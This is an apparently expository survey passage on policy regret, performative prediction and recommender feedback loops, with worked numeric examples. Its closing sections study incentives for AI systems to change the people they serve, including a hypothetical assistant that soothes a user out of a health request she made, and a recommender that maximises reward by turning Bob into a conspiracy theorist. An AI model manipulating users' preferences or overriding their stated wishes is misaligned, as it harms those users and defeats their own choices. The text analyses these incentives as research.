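An opponent with unlimited memory can also defeat a particular algorithm more gradually. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that simulates EXP3, the bandit method described earlier, and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to pick it. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among the K options and loses about 1/K a round. If a program always chose the same option, whichever one it was, its average loss would shrink towards zero.

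### Holding each action for a batch

A guarantee becomes possible if the user has a memory of m rounds, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues choose a batch length τ greater than m and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on batches instead of single rounds:

1. The algorithm picks an action.
2. The learner repeats that action for τ rounds.
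3. The learner gives the algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if it were the loss from one round.

If the algorithm's static regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + T · m/τ + τ

To see why, suppose the learner had played y in one batch. After m rounds of that batch, only y would remain in the user's memory, so the losses from then on would be those of a program that had always played y. Static regret over batches can therefore differ from the right comparison only in the first m rounds of each batch, by at most 1 per round, which adds Tm/τ over T/τ batches. The term τR(T/τ) is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by τ because each of its rounds now lasts τ real ones. The final τ covers any leftover rounds.

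For a bandit with K actions, EXP3's static regret over J batches is at most √(7JK ln K). Longer batches reduce the regret caused by the user's memory but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. Setting the batch length τ in proportion to T^(1/3) gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

The A/B example shows why batches matter. EXP3 without batches starts by picking A and B with equal probability, so the chance that a given run of 20 picks is all B is about one in a million. It would probably settle on A without ever observing the reward B could reach. With batches of about 550 rounds, the regret bound for a million rounds is about 110,000, well below the 300,000 that always showing A would lose. Over 10,000 rounds, the best batch length gives a bound of about 5,200, which is no use because always showing A would lose only 3,000.

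Choosing those batch lengths requires knowing m. The standard choice of τ doesn't, but its bound is proportional to m + 1 and is about 447,000 for a million rounds. A designer who knows m can also ignore the first m rounds of each batch, so that the underlying algorithm needs a guarantee only for losses that don't react to it. Batching also works against comparators that switch actions s times, if the underlying algorithm can follow switches, but this adds sτ to the regret bound. The learner can then follow outside drift while allowing for the user's reactions.

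Later work shows that the T^(2/3) rate is the best possible in general. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that an opponent with bounded memory can force this rate even when the learner sees the loss of every action. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) extends this result to a memory of one round. In its construction, the loss in each round depends on the quality of the previous action, plus a penalty for switching. Seeing the loss of every current action therefore reveals only the quality of the action the learner took in the previous round. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T, the rate for ordinary regret, is 1,000.

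### How the user's reactions fade

Assuming a memory of m rounds is stronger than assuming that the user forgets. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that people can carry information forward in their own actions. Someone who remembers only yesterday, but each day watches whatever they watched the day before, could still be affected by a first recommendation years later. Liu and colleagues instead assume that once the recent history is fixed, the influence of earlier events fades exponentially. They also prove that some form of forgetting is necessary for sublinear regret in their setting.

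*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits the size of the user's reaction but not its duration. The losses can depend on the entire history, as long as the total effect of that history on them is at most of order √T. This assumption suits people who react only slightly or whose reactions soon fade.

*Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) models reactions to repeated exposure more specifically, by letting an option's loss depend on how often the learner has played it in the last m rounds, with different weights for older and newer plays. Without further assumptions, regret can grow almost as fast as 2^m as m increases, until it is nearly proportional to T. The paper therefore assumes that playing some single option repeatedly eventually does better than any other sequence. B in the example satisfies this condition, but the two genres that bore the user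 when repeated do not.

In each stage, their algorithm plays each remaining option for a run of rounds without recording the results, then for an equally long run while recording them. It then drops the options that did clearly worse and makes the next stage longer. Complete policy regret is of order √(KT) + (m + M)K, up to logarithms, where M is an upper limit on m that the designer supplies. The rate is better than T^(2/3) because each option's response to exposure never changes, while the lower bounds above rely on losses that also drift.

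The full bound contains a factor of 800, so with two options it exceeds the maximum possible regret even after a million rounds. In simulations, the algorithm did better than both EXP3 and its batched version. The evidence for the assumption comes mainly from darts and basketball, where players' first attempts are worse than later ones, so it concerns skill rather than taste.

Malik and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in this setting without some limit M below T. If 50 showings of B haven't changed the user's mind, the 51st still might, so somebody has to decide in advance how long to keep showing it.

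### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low static regret can be incompatible, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding standard. Against some opponents, keeping either one sublinear in T makes the other grow in proportion to T.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a clear case. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores more in that round whatever the opponent does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each player scores 0.6 when both cooperate and 0.2 when both defect. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's last move. A learner that always cooperates scores 0.6 a round and has no policy regret against constant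 actions. But its static regret grows in every round, because defecting would have scored more against the same opponent moves. To keep static regret low, the learner must defect in nearly every round. The opponent then defects too, and the learner's policy regret is about 0.4 a round.

The 2018 paper's own example is less convincing. The learner receives a reward of ½ for repeating an action for at least the third time in a row, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever the previous two actions differed. Always playing one action yields ½ per round and has a static regret of ½ per round. But a learner that plays A twice, then B twice, and so on receives 1 and 0 alternately, which averages ½ per round with no regret of either kind. This contradicts the claim in the paper's proof outline that any learner with sublinear static regret must receive almost no reward. The tit-for-tat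 example has no such counterexample, because every act of cooperation adds to static regret.

Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable algorithms with low static regret, since both then have low policy regret too. An algorithm is stable if its choices would hardly differ had the other player's last m moves been different. EXP3 is stable, unlike tit-for-tat.

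Low regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two learners with low static regret end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and score 0.2 each. Their policy regret can also be low, because the 2018 definition replaces only the learner's last m moves, and a stable opponent barely reacts to those. Liu and colleagues use a stronger comparison, with a strategy that runs from the beginning and can respond to the opponent. Under their measure, two tit-for-tat players scoring 0.6 each have sublinear regret.

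### Reactions to a whole policy

An assistant acts at many points in a conversation, and each action affects what comes next. Researchers model this as a Markov game, in which both players' actions influence which state follows. The learner's policy specifies what it does in every state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies opponents who react to the learner's recent policies.

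Here, the learner may have to try nearly every policy, even if the opponent remembers only the current one and always reacts to it in the same way. Two policies that differ in a single state can provoke entirely different reactions, so trying one may reveal nothing about the other. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15.

If the opponent reveals its strategy after each episode, the learner can calculate static regret by testing any other policy against that strategy. This isn't enough to calculate policy regret, because the learner still hasn't seen the strategy the opponent would have used against the other policy.

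Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that it reacts identically to two policies in any state and step where they agree. A learner can then limit the growth of regret to a rate of √T. For a user, consistency would mean that reactions to film recommendations don't depend on how the program recommends music. That is plausible for small adjustments, but someone who has lost trust in the program may well react differently everywhere. The algorithms also have to search through all the policies, so the result concerns how much data a learner needs and doesn't provide a practical method.

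### What the mixture's guarantee still covers

The log-loss bounds for the Bayesian mixture and fixed-share hold for any sequence of answers, even one the program provoked. But each bound compares losses on the same history, so accurate predictions about a user who has seen only A don't show how that user would have answered after 20 rounds of B.

A candidate that models the user's reactions gives each answer a probability that depends on everything the program has shown so far, so we can also use it to predict the answers under a course of action that the program never took. Suppose the mixture consists of two such candidates with equal weights, and the user answers "like" or "dislike". Both candidates initially give A a 0.6 chance of a like and B a 0.5 chance. The growth candidate raises B's chance to 0.9 after 20 showings, while the fixed candidate leaves it at 0.5.

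If the program always shows A, the two candidates give every answer the same probability, so their weights stay at one half no matter how many rounds pass. The mixture's regret is zero, but it has learned nothing about the difference between the candidates, which could be worth 0.3 likes a round.

Showing B can quickly reveal which candidate is right. After 20 showings, if the growth candidate is right, each further answer moves the log odds by about 0.37 nats on average, so about 13 answers bring the odds to 99 to 1. If the fixed candidate is right, about nine answers are enough. The whole test then yields about three fewer likes than showing A would. With fixed-share, the result also fades once the program goes back to A and the candidates agree again.

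*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) turns this kind of testing into an algorithm for settings where the learner sees only part of the state. The algorithm starts with a set of models, each describing the world and how the opponent reacts to the learner's policy. It keeps every model that fits past data nearly as well as the best one, then follows the policy with the highest reward that any remaining model predicts. In the A/B example, it would try B, because the growth candidate predicts 0.9 for B and no other prediction exceeds 0.6.

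The algorithm stays with one policy for a long stretch and discards the first m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts. A model that fits all the old data may be badly wrong about a policy that the learner has never tried, so the algorithm drops the policy as soon as the new data clearly contradict the model used to choose it. Without this check, it could follow a bad policy for a constant fraction of the run.

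Policy regret is then of order √T, up to logarithms, and Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in T. The result requires the true model to be among those considered and the opponent to react similarly to similar policies. The first assumption fails if B needs 200 showings to grow on the user. Both candidates in the example are then wrong, and a test of 30 rounds will favor the fixed one. Testing can also do lasting harm if the user never forgives the program for trying an option.

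### The score itself

Even a learner that knew exactly how the user would react to every course of action would still need a score to compare the options. Policy regret takes that score as given. In the A/B example, the score is the user's rating at the time, so always showing B totals 892 and always showing A totals 600, which gives always showing A a policy regret of 292. If the calculation still allowed for the user's reactions but used the user's initial ratings throughout, always showing A would total 600 and always showing B 500, and the policy regret of always showing A would be zero.

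Which ratings should count depends partly on why B rose to 0.9. The user may have discovered something they were always going to enjoy, or the program may have weakened one taste and replaced it with another. Policy regret is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores.

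## Feedback loops between a retrained model and its users

Calculating policy regret requires working out how users would have reacted to courses of action that nobody tried. When a model stops fitting its users, developers usually collect new data and retrain it, which is simpler. But if the old model influenced the new data, the retrained model will also influence the data used to train the next one.

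### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this loop by letting the data depend on the model. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with a distribution D(θ). The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A performatively stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk.

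Suppose a service uses a single number θ to predict how much users will say they like thrillers, and shows more thrillers when θ is higher. Users who see more thrillers come to like them more and to differ less from one another, so their answers have mean 1 + 0.2θ and variance 1 − 0.3θ. Under squared error, the average loss is the squared gap between θ and the mean, plus the variance:

PR(θ) = (1 − 0.8θ)² + 1 − 0.3θ

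Without the service's influence, the mean answer would be 1. If the service starts by predicting 1, the mean rises to 1.2. Retraining moves the prediction to 1.2, which raises the mean to 1.24, and the next retraining raises it to 1.248. The predictions settle at 1.25, where the prediction equals the mean.

| θ | Mean answer | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| 1.25 (stable) | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
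| 1.48 (optimal) | 1.30 | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.400 | 0.760 |

Loss is lowest at about 1.48, where the prediction is too high by 0.19 on average. That error adds 0.035 to the loss, but users whom the service has pushed further are easier to predict, and the resulting drop in variance reduces the loss by 0.070.

At the stable point, static regret is zero because no other fixed prediction would have done better on the answers the service received. Policy regret is 0.035 a round because a different fixed prediction would have changed those answers and had a lower loss. Retraining can't reach this improvement because each fit is made to the latest answers as if they were fixed.

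### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if users react weakly enough. Their condition involves three quantities:

- ε is the most the data can move per unit change in θ. It uses the earth mover's distance, the average distance one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into another.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes.
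- μ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the model.

Retraining from two different starting models produces models whose distance apart is at most εβ/μ times the original distance. Retraining therefore converges if ε < μ/β. For squared error, β and μ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the thriller example, the fit depends only on the mean, which moves by 0.2 per unit of θ, so each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of its previous value. If the mean were 1 + 1.2θ, each retraining would move the prediction further from the stable point.

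With some users, retraining never settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the answer is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. Whether retraining settles also depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss is linear in θ, even a very weak reaction from users can make retraining jump between the two ends of the permitted range.

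Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. Suppose users push back against the service, so that the mean is 1 − 1.2θ. A service that fits only the latest answers overshoots by more each round. If it fits equal numbers of answers from the last two rounds, the error shrinks by roughly a fifth each round. Averaging two rounds doesn't stop the error from growing when the mean is 1 + 1.2θ, where each error pushes the next one in the same direction.

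These calculations assume unlimited data from every deployment. In practice, after each new answer, a developer has to choose between deploying an updated model, which shifts the data again, and collecting more answers from the current distribution (*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, 2020). Convergence requires some updates, but updating too eagerly can prevent it.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

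Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/μ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. A developer who retrains until the model settles therefore ends up close to the optimum when influence is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can still be far from optimal.

A simplified version of an example from the 2020 paper shows how both can be true. In it, users answer yes with probability 0.6 plus k times the amount by which the predicted probability exceeds one half. The loss is again squared error.

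| k | Stable prediction | Its loss | Optimal prediction | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

With the weaker influence, the two points hardly differ. With the stronger one, retraining still converges, but the lowest loss comes from predicting yes with certainty, which raises the real probability of a yes to 0.9. Yes-or-no answers always become less variable as they become more one-sided, so the example doesn't need a special assumption about variance.

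Strong influence can also make the optimum harder to find. At k = 0.6, the performative risk is concave (it curves downwards), even though squared error is convex for any fixed set of answers. Descent methods still reach the optimum in this example, but a concave curve can have a low point at each end of the range, and these methods may then stop at the worse one. Miller and colleagues identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, and give algorithms that use these conditions to find the optimum with less data than general-purpose methods.

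### Outside drift and induced change together

In the framework so far, deploying the same model in January and in June produces the same data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside drift by mixing two distributions:

D_t(θ) = (1 − ρ_t) · D(θ) + ρ_t · P_t

P_t changes over time regardless of the model, and ρ_t is the share of the data in round t that comes from P_t. When ρ_t is 0, this is the original framework, and when ρ_t is 1, the learner has no influence.

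Suppose half the answers about thrillers come from users who react to the service as before, and half from people who never see its recommendations. If the second group's mean answer is 1, the stable point is 1.11. If a hit series then raises that mean to 2, the stable point moves to 1.67, leaving the old model 0.56 away. One retraining reduces the distance to 0.056, and the next reduces it to 0.0056.

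In general, each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − ρ_t)εβ/μ. The condition for this to shrink the distance in every round is

ε < μ / ((1 − ρ_min) · β)

where ρ_min is the smallest outside share in any round. People who don't react therefore make retraining more stable. If the mean among reacting users were 1 + 1.5θ, retraining on them alone would diverge, but with an equal share of other people each retraining would reduce the distance by a quarter.

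Since the stable and optimal points now move, Lee and Zrnic measure regret against the whole sequence of them. Stability regret is the learner's total performative risk minus that of the stable point in each round. Optimality regret uses the optimal point in each round instead. For retraining, they prove

stability regret ≤ L' / (1 − κ) · (initial distance + path length of the stable points)

where κ is the largest contraction factor and L' is the steepest slope of the performative risk. Path length, which measured gradual drift earlier, returns because every movement of the stable point leaves the model behind by that amount, and later retraining then closes the gap geometrically. If outside drift is slow, or makes up little of the data, the path is short. If the outside distribution jumps around unpredictably, it can grow as fast as the number of rounds.

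Low stability regret is a modest achievement. In the original thriller example, a service that always used the optimal prediction would have a stability regret of −0.035 per round, because the stable point isn't the best model even for its own round.

The regret bound also depends on how many answers the learner collects before each deployment. Without outside drift, Lee and Zrnic's bound over T deployments grows with √T if the learner updates after every answer. The bound can stay constant if the learner collects more answers before each successive deployment, but regret is summed over deployments, so it doesn't reflect the extra answers. If the learner collects k² answers before the k-th deployment, 100 deployments need about 338,000 answers, compared with 100 for the learner that updates after every answer.

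A learner has to test its own influence to pursue the optimal point. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that gives each half of the population a slightly different model and moves towards the one with the lower loss. In the thriller example, a service at the stable point of 1.25 might try 1.15 and 1.35. The losses would be 0.661 and 0.601 respectively, so it would raise θ, even though retraining on its existing answers would leave θ unchanged. If the performative risk is convex in every round, the optimality regret is of order d√T · (1 + path length), where d is the number of parameters. Under a further condition from Miller and colleagues, convexity requires the strength of the influence to be at most half the limit for retraining.

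Lee and Zrnic tested stability regret with credit records from 30,000 people, simulating how applicants would adjust their records to improve their scores. When the outside distribution changed at random each round, regret was lower if ρ fell quickly, but when that distribution stayed fixed, regret was lower if ρ stayed high. Both results match the bound, but the simulated applicants followed a formula that suits the theory. Retraining never uses ρ, so it can follow a mixture of outside drift and learner-induced shift without separating them.

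### Tastes that move towards what people watch

Performative prediction in this form also has no memory. Users react to the current model alone, so withdrawing it would undo its influence at once. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* lets the effects accumulate. In its model, described earlier, the inner product of the taste vector p and the recommended item's vector q measures how much the user likes the item. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

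p + h · (p · q) · q

rescaled to length one, where h is the user's sensitivity. If the service keeps recommending the same item, each recommendation divides the tangent of the angle between taste and item by 1 + h.

With h = 0.1, an item the user barely likes at first, at 0.2 out of 1, reaches 0.9 after 25 recommendations. The service's total regret, measured against a perfect score in every round, stays at about 12 however long it continues. If the user likes the item at 0.9 from the start, the regret is about 0.6. In the long run, almost any item is good enough if the user doesn't dislike it at the start. Even if the service must learn from noisy ratings whether the user dislikes an item, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

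The paper calls this side effect mode collapse. Users whose tastes start near the same item all converge on it, so a population with many different tastes ends up with only as many tastes as there are repeatedly shown items.

Low regret here depends on scoring each item by the user's taste at the time. The paper also considers a score for how close the user's current taste stays to the initial one. The same recommendations rate very differently on the two scores.

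| Initial liking for the repeated item | Regret by current taste, 10,000 rounds | Regret by closeness to initial taste, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | about 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 12 | about 8,000 |

Under the second score, repeatedly showing any item that doesn't exactly match the user's initial taste causes regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Mixing items at random can do much better. If a user's taste lies halfway between thrillers and comedies, showing each with equal probability makes their pulls on that taste cancel on average. With a suitable range of items, the paper finds probabilities that keep the taste near its starting point, and regret grows only logarithmically.

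That guarantee requires users to become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If their sensitivity stays constant, each recommendation keeps shifting their tastes a little, and their tastes never settle. The service also needs to know each user's initial taste. The paper gives conditions under which the service can infer this from the user's reactions, although each recommendation it uses to do so also changes that taste.

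### A generative model and its users' tastes

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds retraining to this setting. In each round, a model generates several candidates, users pick the ones they like, and the developer trains the next model on those picks. Meanwhile, users' tastes move towards what the model produces. The developer can also mix in reference data from another source, such as real photographs.

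Write p(x) for the share of item x in the model's output and w for the users' taste. The reward r(x) is the inner product of w with a vector of x's features. Users pick a candidate with probability proportional to e^(c·r(x)), which for two candidates is the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards multiplied by c. The two updates are

new p(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · p(x) · H(x)

new w = (1 − b) · w + b · (average features of the new output)

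Here s is the share of training data that comes from the model, p_ref is the reference distribution, and b is the speed at which tastes adapt. H(x) is the factor by which users' picks raise or lower the share of x. When users choose among many candidates, H(x) is e^(c·r(x)) divided by its average over the model's output.

The first update has the same form as fixed-share weighting. Users' picks multiply each item's share, as Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight, and the reference data then restore some of the share that less popular items lost. Without reference data, nothing stops them from disappearing.

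Wei and colleagues prove that when s = 1, any single item can take over permanently, so that the model produces only that item and the users' taste matches it exactly. The system converges to such a state if it starts close enough to it. They describe this as lock-in by whichever item has an initial advantage, but the theorem covers only large advantages. When the items have no features in common, the theorem requires that one item already makes up more than 87.5 per cent of the output and that the users' taste is close to that item.

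With enough reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, so the users' initial taste doesn't affect the outcome. At this equilibrium, the users' taste w equals the average features of the output. A developer who chooses the reference data and their share therefore also determines the users' final taste.

The proven condition for a single equilibrium requires more than five sixths of the data to be reference data, even when users choose almost at random. At c = 5, the value in the experiments, the model's own share s would have to be below about one part in ten billion. This is a worst-case limit, and far less reference data may be enough. One can solve for the equilibria directly when there are two items with no features in common, a balanced reference and many candidates. In that case, once tastes have caught up with the model, each round multiplies a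 small lead for either item by s(1 + c/2). The balanced mix is therefore the only equilibrium as long as s is at most 2/(2 + c), which is 0.29 at c = 5.

Wei and colleagues experimented with an image generator trained on pictures from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round it generated 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000 of them, and the model trained on a total of 5,000 images, which in some runs included reference images spread evenly over the classes. Without reference images, users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent within 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model to cats. When reference images made up nine tenths of the training data, the output stayed close to even across the classes, whichever of the two users initially preferred.

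These results are better evidence about the model than about changing tastes. With b at 0.01, tastes adapt so slowly that about 82 per cent of the initial difference between the aeroplane lovers and the cat lovers would remain after 20 rounds. The two runs with reference data may have had similar outputs, but their users' tastes can't yet have reached a common equilibrium. In the runs without reference data, the users started with the taste the model eventually converged on, so fixed preferences could have produced much the same collapse.

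Wei and colleagues also tested whether a developer could cheaply keep rare classes in the output. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8 per cent of it, but reference images of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as the cheapest images.

| Reference data | Model's own share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
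| Even across classes | 0.50 | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even across classes | 0.20 | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The method met the target for a third less than the even mix that also met it. It assumes the worst case, in which users pick no images from the protected classes. The reference data must then supply the full 8 per cent for each of the four protected classes, so about 97 per cent of the reference images must come from them. In the theoretical model, the 8 per cent minimum holds in every round after the first, whether or not the equilibrium is unique. But the minimum applies only to the output, and users may still lose interest in those classes.

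### Which benchmarks a recommender can match

A recommender that doesn't know how tastes will adapt also needs a realistic standard for measuring its regret. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a service that shows a menu of k out of n items in each round. The user picks one with a probability proportional to its current score, and the scores depend on the user's memory, defined as the share of past picks that went to each item. The service receives a reward for the item picked, such as advertising revenue, and rewards can change arbitrarily over time.

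No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed policy for choosing menus, even when given the exact rule for how the user's tastes respond. Suppose users prefer what they have picked most often, and advertisers pay nothing for the first 500,000 rounds. After that, advertisers pay for either thrillers or cartoons, and nobody can tell in advance which. The best fixed policy in hindsight would have built up the profitable taste from the beginning. A service that built up the wrong one can't quickly reverse it, because another 1,000 picks add only about 0.2 per cent to the user's history.

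Agarwal and Brown therefore use a weaker benchmark, the set of item mixes that the service can produce whatever the user's memory is. Suppose menus have two items, and three items currently have scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. The service can make the user pick all three equally often by putting the third item in every menu and alternating the other two beside it. If some memory could lower the third item's score to 0.4, the service could not produce an even mix from that memory, so the even mix would not belong to the benchmark.

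Against this benchmark, their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. If every item's score stays high enough, the benchmark includes approximately all sufficiently varied mixes. A service can therefore guarantee low regret compared with varied recommendations, but not compared with patterns that lead users down a "rabbit hole" of ever more similar content. But the benchmark can be far below what the service might achieve. For example, if all scores are always equal and menus have five items, no mix in the benchmark can give an item more than one pick in five.

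A recommendation service can meet more ambitious benchmarks when users gradually forget their past picks. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) gives older picks less weight, so that those from about the last T^c rounds dominate the user's memory. It also assumes that an item's score stays within a fixed factor of a value that rises with the item's share of that memory, so people generally like what is familiar. The service can then compete with almost any mix of items, including one in which the user picks the same item in nearly every round. Its regret is of order T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the user and the number of items.

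The rate is lowest when the horizon is √T. Over a million rounds, this horizon is 1,000 rounds, and each of the rate's two terms is about 32,000. With a horizon of about 250,000 rounds, the second term alone is about 500,000, because tastes change too slowly for the service to respond when rewards change. Shorter horizons also raise the rate, because tastes change while the service is still measuring them. The full bound contains the fourth power of the number of items, so even with ten items it guarantees nothing over a million rounds.

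Without the assumption about familiarity, finding the best mix that a user's tastes can sustain is computationally intractable in general, even when the service has a complete description of the user and rewards never change. If the user's memory is also very short, any algorithm can have regret proportional to the number of rounds over very long runs, even against the weaker benchmark.

Where the stronger guarantee holds, the service achieves it by changing the user's tastes. The algorithm first measures how the user responds, then chooses menus that gradually move the user's memory towards the items with the highest rewards. Since people like what is familiar, the user picks those items more and more often. The rewards in this model belong to the service, so its regret can be low whether or not users are better off with their new tastes.

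## Why a learner can gain by changing the preferences it learns

The service in the last model earned its rewards from advertisers, so those rewards could conflict with the user's interests. But a learner can also gain by changing people even when its score comes entirely from their evaluations. In earlier examples, a learner lowered its static regret by making the alternatives worse, or its loss by making users more predictable. A learner that simply tries to satisfy people has two further ways to gain. It can change the person so that they give higher scores, or it can leave the person unchanged and steer its own estimate of what they want towards something easier to provide.

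Carroll and colleagues' 2024 work on changing reward functions gives an everyday example of an assistant changing a user's preferences. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But training has optimised the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she returns to fast food. She really is satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

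### Making the person part of the model

The usual model for planning over many steps is a Markov decision process, which is like the Markov game described earlier but without an opponent. One reward function scores every step, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so deceiving someone counts as changing them. The system's actions move both the outside state s and the person:

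probability of the next s and θ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, even one taken when the person was in a different state. For example, someone can object now to a future in which they are happily manipulated.

Folding θ into the state and keeping a single reward function gives an ordinary decision process again. But the obvious way to do this scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, and Carroll and colleagues want to leave open which of the person's preferences to score by.

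In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his old self.

| Who does the scoring | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Before he believes in conspiracy theories, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so someone has to choose which set to use when scoring policies.

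One natural choice is to let each moment be scored by the Bob of that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

real-time reward = Σ R_θ(t)(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning effectively maximise this total, because each click depends on the user's preferences at the time. The policy regret example with items A and B used the same kind of score.

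Bob starts with his original preferences, so the first step of influence gets a reward of −100. Each later step gets 100, because Bob is by then a conspiracy theorist and scores the influence by his new preferences. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. For any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy under the real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

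### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, which takes a "do nothing" action at every step, to represent how a person would have changed without the system. A policy influences the person if it gives the possible sequences of cognitive states different probabilities than inaction would. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

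The definition covers preserved tastes and side effects, which the word "influence" might not suggest. If a teenager would have outgrown prank videos but a service keeps the teenager interested, the service has influenced the teenager, although the taste never changed. An objective that rewards only unpredictable behaviour doesn't refer to the user, but it has an influence incentive if that behaviour happens to alter the user's tastes. Earlier definitions in this field counted only influence that helps the system score higher. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader one because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably harmless.

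The baseline is harder to define for a recommender, because it always shows something. In another example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different baseline could change whether the same recommendations count as influence.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Bob's numbers were chosen to make influence pay quickly, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. It applies to decision processes that meet these conditions:

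- There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one.
- The person changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
- Once changed, the person never changes back.

Let r₀ be the highest long-run average score per step that the system can get from the original person without ever influencing them. Let r₁ be the long-run average score per step that some policy gets from the person after changing them. If r₁ is greater than r₀, the real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

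The proof works because the system loses a fixed amount of reward once, by reaching the right state and taking the influence action, while its advantage grows by r₁ − r₀ with every later step. In Bob's case, the first step is 110 points worse than doing nothing and each later step is 90 points better, so two later steps more than make up for the loss. The theorem doesn't formally apply to Bob, since he recovers as soon as the system stops, but it would apply if he never recovered, with r₀ = 10 and r₁ = 100.

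The condition compares scores from two versions of the person, and it isn't obvious that this comparison is meaningful. Carroll and colleagues give a second example where it leads to an odd result. The original person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. Yet over ten steps, the best policy under the real-time reward is to influence the person for nine steps and do nothing on the last.

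| Who does the scoring | Do nothing for ten steps | Influence for nine steps, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are at each step | 50 | 185 |
| The original person throughout | 50 | 5 |
| The changed person throughout | 250 | 205 |

The system gains by changing the person only because the changed person adds 20 points to every score. If that constant were below 5, the system would no longer gain. The constant cannot be inferred from comparisons between options, because they determine only relative rewards. The theorem is therefore easier to apply where scores come on a common scale, such as clicks or minutes watched, than where they come from comparisons.

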